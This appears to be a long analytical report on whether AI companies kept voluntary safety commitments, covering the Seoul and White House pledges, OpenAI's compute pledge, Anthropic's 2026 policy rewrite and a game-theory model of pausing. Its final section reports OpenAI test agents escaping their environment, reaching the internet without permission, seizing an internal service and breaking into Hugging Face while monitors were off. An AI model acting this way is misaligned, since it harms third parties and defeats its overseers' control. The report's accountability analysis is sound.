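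Six signatories broke their promise to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues' study of these frameworks lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing despite their commitments. IBM and Samsung also signed, but the study lists them neither among these six nor among the twelve that published. Each company signed in its own name, and the promise to publish had no exemption for companies that were behind. It would therefore be a weak defence for a company on the list to say that the commitments concern only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that it had none.

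Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek had published a framework, but only Mistral has a breach on its record, because DeepSeek never signed the commitments. Alibaba also never signed and has not published a framework. Counting breaches without counting promises therefore favours companies that commit to nothing.

### A promise changed after the event

Anthropic openly withdrew its pause promise in 2026, which is probably the best-known revision of a safety commitment. A revision by xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, is less clear-cut. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds.

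xAI could say that a draft promises nothing. But it had also promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, and if the draft doesn't count, xAI missed that deadline by six months. It can hardly rely on the draft to meet the deadline and then disown it when a model crosses the thresholds.

Even if the draft was binding, exceeding a threshold isn't a breach in itself, because frameworks usually allow a model above the threshold to be released with extra safeguards. An investigator would have to find out which safeguards the draft required and whether Grok 4 had them. Removing the thresholds in August could not change whether the July release was a breach.

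A revision can also be a breach. The Seoul signatories may change their approach, but they promised to announce such changes publicly and give their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without clear justification. A signatory that weakened its framework without any public explanation broke that promise, even if it was free to make the change.

### Promises too loose to break

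In one of the White House commitments, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. They also noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Whether Meta kept this promise depends on what "protecting children" means, which no internal document could settle.

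Even the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, which sounds more concrete, can be hard to judge. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety work, told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

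Outsiders can at least question a company about a more specific commitment. The White House commitments include testing for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. In 2024 Microsoft and Meta did not appear to be testing for it. Meta replied that it assessed its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. If Meta's models were powerful enough for the commitment to cover them, an outsider can judge whether that assessment is a close enough substitute.

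### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's pledge of computing power is the hardest of these cases to classify. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn this, and said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that week and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

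OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and promising to "keep elevating our safety work". They also described a shift from theoretical work on controlling future models towards testing models in development.

This is strong evidence that the team did not get enough compute, but it does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its commitment. OpenAI had pledged the compute to a problem rather than to a team. In the announcement, it called Superalignment its main bet but said that many teams would contribute, so the team's budget may not include all the compute that OpenAI devoted to the problem.

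OpenAI also gave no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. At 5% a year, OpenAI should have delivered a little over 4% of its July 2023 compute by May 2024. If the rest was due in the fourth year, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver most of the compute. The pledge also gets easier to keep as OpenAI buys more chips, because the 20% applies only to compute secured by July 2023.

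The result is therefore "impossible to check from outside", though the available evidence points towards a breach. OpenAI's records of how it allocated compute would probably show whether it broke the commitment. The people who knew most had reason to keep quiet. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

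Kahn's reporting also contains rare evidence that a board failure can lead to a commitment failure. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. Sources also said that without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its share. Another source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start.

### Google's late safety report

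Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".

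Google published a short model card, as developers call these reports, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It added 17 pages with details of specific tests on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI (2025), which called the release "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

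Google had made several relevant promises, and the verdict is not the same for all of them. The White House commitment to publish safety reports almost certainly covered this model, since Google itself said the model led the field. Google did publish a report, but the companies had not agreed a deadline, so the commitment is too vague to judge whether Google's timing broke it. Most people would expect a safety report to be released with the product, because that is when it is most useful.

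In paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it ran internal tests before the release, but outsiders can't verify this. Google admitted to TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, only after the release. That probably didn't break the commitment, because the paragraph calls for considering outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background paper for the letter, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this paragraph.

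Paragraph VIII is more of a problem for Google. In April the company did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. According to PauseAI, the first model card did not mention outside testing, the update mentioned external testers without naming them, and further reports up to June still did not disclose whether governments were involved. In August Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research.

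Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but Google published several reports on the model without including this information, so it can't blame a lack of time. This looks like a breach that lasted about five months, until Google answered a journalist's question. Calling the model "experimental" doesn't change that, because by early April Google had opened it to all free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

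Like Google, OpenAI has released a product before publishing its safety report. It launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's.

### Scoring sixteen companies on what they publish

Wang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 30 yes-or-no indicators for each of 16 companies. They took the wording of every indicator straight from the White House commitments.

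Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using the same rules. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

Wang and colleagues give the mean as 52% in one published abstract and 54% in another, so the figure of 53% is not quite settled. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for that commitment, and no company met all three.

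This method counts a promise as unmet if the company publishes no evidence of meeting it. For example, a hypothetical company that meets 24 of 30 equally weighted indicators but publishes evidence for only 15 would score 50%, even though it has done 80% of what it promised. A company that meets only 15 indicators and documents all of them would also score 50%.

A score can overstate what a company has done, because some points were given too easily. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it, as with Meta and child protection.

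The scoring used no leaks or press reports. OpenAI's 83% includes a point for advancing safety research while, by Kahn's account, it was depriving its best-known safety team of the compute it needed. The point may be deserved, since OpenAI did publish safety research, but a yes-or-no indicator can't show how much of the promised effort went into it.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments. They may behave better than the others or document their behaviour better.

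### Grading the policies themselves

Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, graded the text of safety frameworks. A framework scored higher on each criterion if it covered the practice more fully, such as stating the maximum risk the company will accept, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". A company that copied the best provision from any of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores. The study discloses a conflict of interest, since the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

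Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Public evidence of keeping White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Content of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies rank the companies in a similar order, but neither tests whether a company follows its own framework. A company could score well for promising to stop training at a stated threshold, then keep training after a model crosses it. Its record would be worse than that of a company that scored poorly because it promised only to consider extra safeguards, but added them every time.

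Meta's framework narrowly outscored Google's because Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. But AI Lab Watch, a rating that also covers safety practices outside the frameworks, gives Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate those that do less, and say that outsiders cannot identify these companies without independent audits.

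## When the promise changes and the board stays in place: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's safety framework scored highest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the framework and dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. This happened without a boardroom crisis, so the case shows how a company can drop a safety promise while the directors responsible for it remain on the board.

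### The promise before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to the models available at the time. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, and required security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever it could build them faster than it could protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

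The 2023 policy had one narrow exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. A footnote said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, kept the wider exception in footnote 17. If any developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to admit how much risk AI systems posed, including its own,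 and work hard to persuade the US government to act.

The explicit duty to pause in version 2.2 was also narrower than many people remember. It applied to training a model that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so by 2026 the important promise was the general one not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next test of that promise would have been ASL-4. Anthropic expected ASL-4 to include protection against theft by governments but had not yet written the detailed requirements.

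### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
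| Models that help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Protection against theft by governments | Anthropic requires or expects it at the higher thresholds | Anthropic recommends it to the industry |
| Models that can replace an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risk from models with the wrong goals is acceptable | Anthropic drops this threshold and keeps a higher one |
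| Public reporting | Summaries of test results with new models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Plans for upcoming tests and safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the dangers under control, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, though a cautious company would be under the most pressure to cut corners in a race like that.

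Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and promises more only if competitors do more or it has a clear lead. This matters more than the loss of the word "pause" because it reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic once needed evidence that a competitor was reckless before it could do less, but now it
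 doesn't have to do more on competitors' account until there is evidence that they are careful. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The Risk Reports and the Roadmap are meant to make up for some of this. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its public models and some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The Roadmap lists goals such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic calls these goals public targets, "not hard commitments", so missing one would be embarrassing but not a breach.

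### Four more versions by July

According to its list of versions, Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current in mid-November.

In version 3.1, Anthropic responded to readers who had asked whether it could still pause. It said it was free to do so whenever it saw fit, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Outsiders could never show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing, so this wording adds nothing they could enforce.

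Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened an internal check. Version 3.0 had promised the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must see the full text, and the rest get a redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material, which seem like fair reasons for a company that fears theft. But fewer people can now notice when a public report leaves out something important.

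Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to publish Risk Reports on time. The first came out in February and the second on 14 August, about ten days before the six-month deadline. The August report covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap that version 3.4 allows. Before that version, a report had to cover every public model available on the day it appeared. Anthropic kept its promise, but it had made the promise easier to keep five weeks earlier by allowing this gap.

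### Who approved the rewrite

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". Version 3.0 therefore needed the board's approval, but the trustees only had to be consulted. Neither the new policy nor the announcement records a vote or what the trustees advised.

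Holden Karnofsky, who is neither a director nor a trustee, has publicly taken the most responsibility for the policy rewrite. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it.

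Of the four questions about boards, only the one about the directors' willingness is in doubt here. The directors had the authority to refuse, a year of work left time to inform them, and nobody is known to have reversed their decisions. But they would have voted the same way whether they found the arguments convincing or had stopped resisting management. There is no evidence that the board failed, but approving what management wanted doesn't show that the board could have stopped it.

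### Anthropic's reasons

The company's official explanation is a collective action problem, in which each company acts sensibly on its own but the result is worse for all of them. The danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

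In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and they had not. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible".

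Karnofsky's account reveals more about the timing. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise when it had begun to expect that keeping it would require major sacrifices. Karnofsky denies that a new view of the political climate prompted the change and presents it mainly as fixing a bad design.

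The design did have a flaw. If declaring a model dangerous has ruinous consequences, the people judging it have a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky reports that the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". This argument deserves serious attention because it doesn't flatter Anthropic. It also suggests that outsiders should check Anthropic's earlier findings about which thresholds its models had crossed.

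Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed many departments to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common deadline. He is less sure that it was worth the effort.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said that people had made career decisions based on that promise. Another recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen few details of who had promised what. He had already conceded in the post that people could easily get the impression of a binding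 promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

A third reader objected that a company which can rewrite a commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), lists many promises that Anthropic abandoned, including the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and observes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Another commenter noted that both Karnofsky and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic went public. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

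A critic who calls the change a breach would need to show that Anthropic trained or released a model while the old wording prohibited it. The most doubtful case is Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that such judgements were getting harder to make with confidence. If that judgement was wrong, version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from a model with the wrong goals were acceptable. Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards and published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk the same day, so even a mistaken judgement would probably not have triggered a pause.

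Anthropic may not have fully followed its own rules for changing its policy. Version 2.2 required the company to publish a new version before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and its log entry is two sentences long, with a link to an explanation. (The new policy allows same-day publication.) If this was a breach, it was trivial, since the company explained the main changes publicly and at length, as it had promised at Seoul.

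Anthropic has admitted to other small breaches. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had left some standard techniques out of other tests, which could have made a model look less capable than it was. It judged the risk to be minimal. It also revised the commitment by extending the interval between tests to six months.

Removing the pause promise is therefore also a revision. If employees privately assured people that Anthropic would never remove it, they may have broken their word, but those assurances were not part of the published commitment. A revision can still do damage, because a promise to pause is useful only if it lasts until pausing would hurt the company, and this one did not. Anyone deciding how far to rely on voluntary commitments should give such a revision nearly as much weight as a breach, since in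 both cases the promise is gone when it is needed.

### A mixed verdict from two researchers

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They published their assessment on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect.

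After studying the policy more closely, they came to value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap in particular because both make Anthropic more transparent, although both still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. They also compared Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the exception in footnote 17, but it would then have been tempted to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third option, dropping the promise openly and reporting more, because it avoided both drawbacks.

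Williams and Freund are less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the exception had always made the promise conditional. Someone who thought a pause more likely would see a bigger loss. They also say the company could have done better, for example by promising a minimum amount of staff or money for its safety goals, or by requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. Such promises would have been a small burden and would not have depended on competitors. They add that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if it believes its own argument. They also worry that companies that copied the old policy will now copy the retreat but not the extra reporting.

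### A game with two companies

A simple model from game theory makes Anthropic's main argument easier to test. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause or continue, and each scores every possible outcome. The scores are invented, and the first in each cell is Company A's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Either way, A gets 1 more by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

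Replacing A's directors changes nothing if the new ones score the outcomes the same way. Even directors who care only about safety would choose similar numbers if they believed the world is safer with their own company in front. To pause regardless of what B did, they would have to value a pause by A alone at more than 1 and a joint pause at more than 4. The same is true of trustees who elect directors.

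If a regulator fines each company 1.5 for continuing, A gets 2.5 instead of 4 when B pauses, and loses 0.5 instead of gaining 1 when B continues, so pausing is now better for A in both cases. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, while a smaller one only makes continuing less profitable.

A voluntary promise penalizes only the company that made it, because breaking it damages that company's reputation. If the penalty is below 1, the company breaks or withdraws the promise. If it is above 1, the company pauses while its competitor continues, and ends up with 0 instead of 1. A promise that only one company makes therefore either fails or hurts the company that keeps it, which is essentially Anthropic's complaint about its old policy.

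### Objections to the game

Karnofsky wrote that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the company's official explanation. The game assumes that both companies would prefer a joint pause to a race. If B would rather race, no agreement will help, and the penalty has to be larger. For example, if B valued a joint pause at 0 instead of 3, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to make B pause alongside A.

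The scores could also be wrong in the other direction. If two companies racing each other would probably cause a catastrophe, both continuing might score −1 instead of 1. A company facing a competitor that will not stop would then do better to pause, which scores 0. The argument that pausing alone is pointless should therefore be less convincing to someone who expects a race to end in disaster.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each pauses only as long as the other does. A company that stops pausing gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3), then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). That can be enough to keep both pausing if they care about the future and can see what the other is doing. Anthropic's remaining promise to match careful competitors is somewhat similar, but it requires strong evidence about their safeguards, and competitors rarely publish enough.

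A company can also add safeguards without pausing. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for its competitors and found the burden reasonable, so the game applies only to safeguards that would make a company fall behind. The value of a pause by one company is also uncertain. Williams and Freund think it could prompt others to act, but Karnofsky fears that people would mostly dismiss it as a false alarm while the evidence of danger is unclear.

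This weakens the claim that Anthropic had no choice, because that claim depends on scores nobody can measure. It still doesn't show that better directors alone would have preserved the promise.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic's structure is supposed to produce directors who judge these outcomes differently from ordinary investors, because trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors.

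The Trust was slow to reach that majority. TIME reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by that November, but Anthropic did not announce until 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. They may not have been a majority when the board considered version 3.0. It would help to know whether the trustees chose to wait or met resistance.

Even with a majority, the trustees are two steps away from any decision about a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do next, then inform the board and the Trust. Trustees who disagreed would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them with others who would.

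The rewrite gave the Trust one direct power. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Footnote 17 of the old policy did not require this. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and a veto over who carries it out. The trustees gained a larger formal role in safety decisions in the same months that Anthropic reduced what it promised.

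These powers are less secure than the right to elect directors because they exist only in the policy. The board must consult the Trust before removing them, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent. The trustees' main protection is that they could replace directors who tried to remove these powers. The Trust has already lost the quarterly report that the 2023 policy promised it on how well the company was carrying out its commitments. By 2025, the policy promised regular updates on serious violations only to the board.

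### Who can overrule the Trust

A supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers. This failsafe could make the trustees back down before a confrontation, as Fried and Reiter expect guardians to do when they can be removed. How serious that threat is depends on who holds the votes.

The share offering in late 2026 made the founders central to that question. Anthropic's prospectus, first published in October, describes the founders as holding 50.1% of the vote. If they vote together, they win any decision that needs a simple majority of all votes, and the other stockholders cannot form a supermajority without them.

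If the failsafe counts votes in the same way, outside investors can no longer use it against the founders' wishes. This protects the Trust only while the founders support it, and they include the chief executive, whom the trustees may one day need to restrain. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, the founders would need only another 16.6% of the votes to change the Trust's powers. The calculation would be different if the failsafe counted each class of stock separately or left out the founders' shares. The 50.1% figure alone therefore can't show whether the Trust is safe, but it does show that the founders could threaten it as well as investors.

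### A trust that has never fought in public

The trustees have never openly opposed Anthropic's executives. Supporters could say that the company is run well enough that the trustees do not need to intervene, or that executives avoid proposals the Trust would reject. Critics could answer that the trustees are too weak or too poorly informed to object, or that they know stockholders can overrule them. Outsiders would also not see private disagreements, whoever won them.

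Evidence is useful only if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a strong trust would have an 80% chance of getting through these years without a public fight, and a weak one a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the chance of a strong trust from 50% to 47% after seeing no public fight. These percentages are guesses, but any plausible ones would give a similarly small change.

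The trustees had a clear occasion to object when the policy was rewritten, so their silence about it is slightly more informative than their silence in an ordinary month. It would count against them if they had objected privately and lost, or had never received a serious explanation. If they had studied the collective action argument and agreed with it, the Trust would have worked as designed, even though the promise was dropped. A refusal to approve a Risk Report that executives wanted, followed by a lasting delay, would be far better evidence of the Trust's strength.

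## When both may have failed: OpenAI's security incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI has published far more about this event than Anthropic has about its board's part in dropping the pause promise. But most of what OpenAI published is about what the agents did, and judging the board or the commitments requires knowing what people knew and decided.

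### The decisions, by date

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Agents from two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and the account of Hugging Face's disclosure comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

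| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
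| 5–6 July | Staff fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
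| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff connected the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role publicly |

The team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May, and the responders noticed it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. They did have evidence that agents had taken over an internal service, and the tests were running again two days later.

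OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on how serious this was. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it went further and admitted error, writing that they "should have".

OpenAI disclosed the incident only a day after connecting the activity on its own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face, but making that connection took a week. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the activity on its own systems. But Hugging Face had already caught and contained the break-in on its side, and it helped OpenAI confirm that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

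Two further claims would make OpenAI's conduct look much worse, but so far they are only allegations. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the Times, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, warning that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. The Times relied on unnamed workers and on messages it had seen. California has also sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

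### Which promises covered the tests

OpenAI's safety framework in July 2026 was the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, but said that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore can't argue that the new document had replaced it.

A common criticism is that OpenAI ran the tests with its usual safeguards switched off. For refusals, OpenAI was following its own framework, which calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.

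OpenAI separately chose not to monitor the tests. It uses other AI systems to read its models' written reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour, but it admitted that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered riskier.

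Not For Private Gain contrasts the missing monitors with OpenAI's earlier statements that monitoring is important, including a March 2026 post on how it watched its internal coding agents. But describing how it monitors coding agents is not a promise to monitor hacking tests. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight during testing. To prove a breach, the state would need a specific statement that covered these tests.

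Since August, OpenAI has required such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test. If that rule had been public and in force in July, the unmonitored tests would have clearly breached it. But OpenAI's commitments at the time allowed it to skip the monitoring.

The framework's scope is less clear. It applies mainly to "deployments", including "significant agents deployed only internally" when they are a large advance in capability. It does not specify whether running a model in a test counts as deployment, and it leaves ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's leadership appoints.

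A model rated "High" for hacking must have "appropriate security controls" even while OpenAI is still developing it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had that rating and the research model was more capable, so the research model presumably qualified too. The required controls include isolated workloads, staff on call around the clock, and access limited to what each job needs. OpenAI had on-call staff, who answered the June alert. But by design it had given many research workloads the same login details, which is hard to reconcile with limiting access.

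The list of these controls begins "We will require", though OpenAI could answer that it comes from an appendix of "illustrative examples". The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to follow each practice but could decide how. On that reading, the requirements are too vague to judge anything but the most serious neglect.

The framework also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking ability. Whether the research model's deployment was large-scale depends on whether one counts people or agents. Only a small number of employees used the model, but Not For Private Gain says roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment"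 because it generally does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

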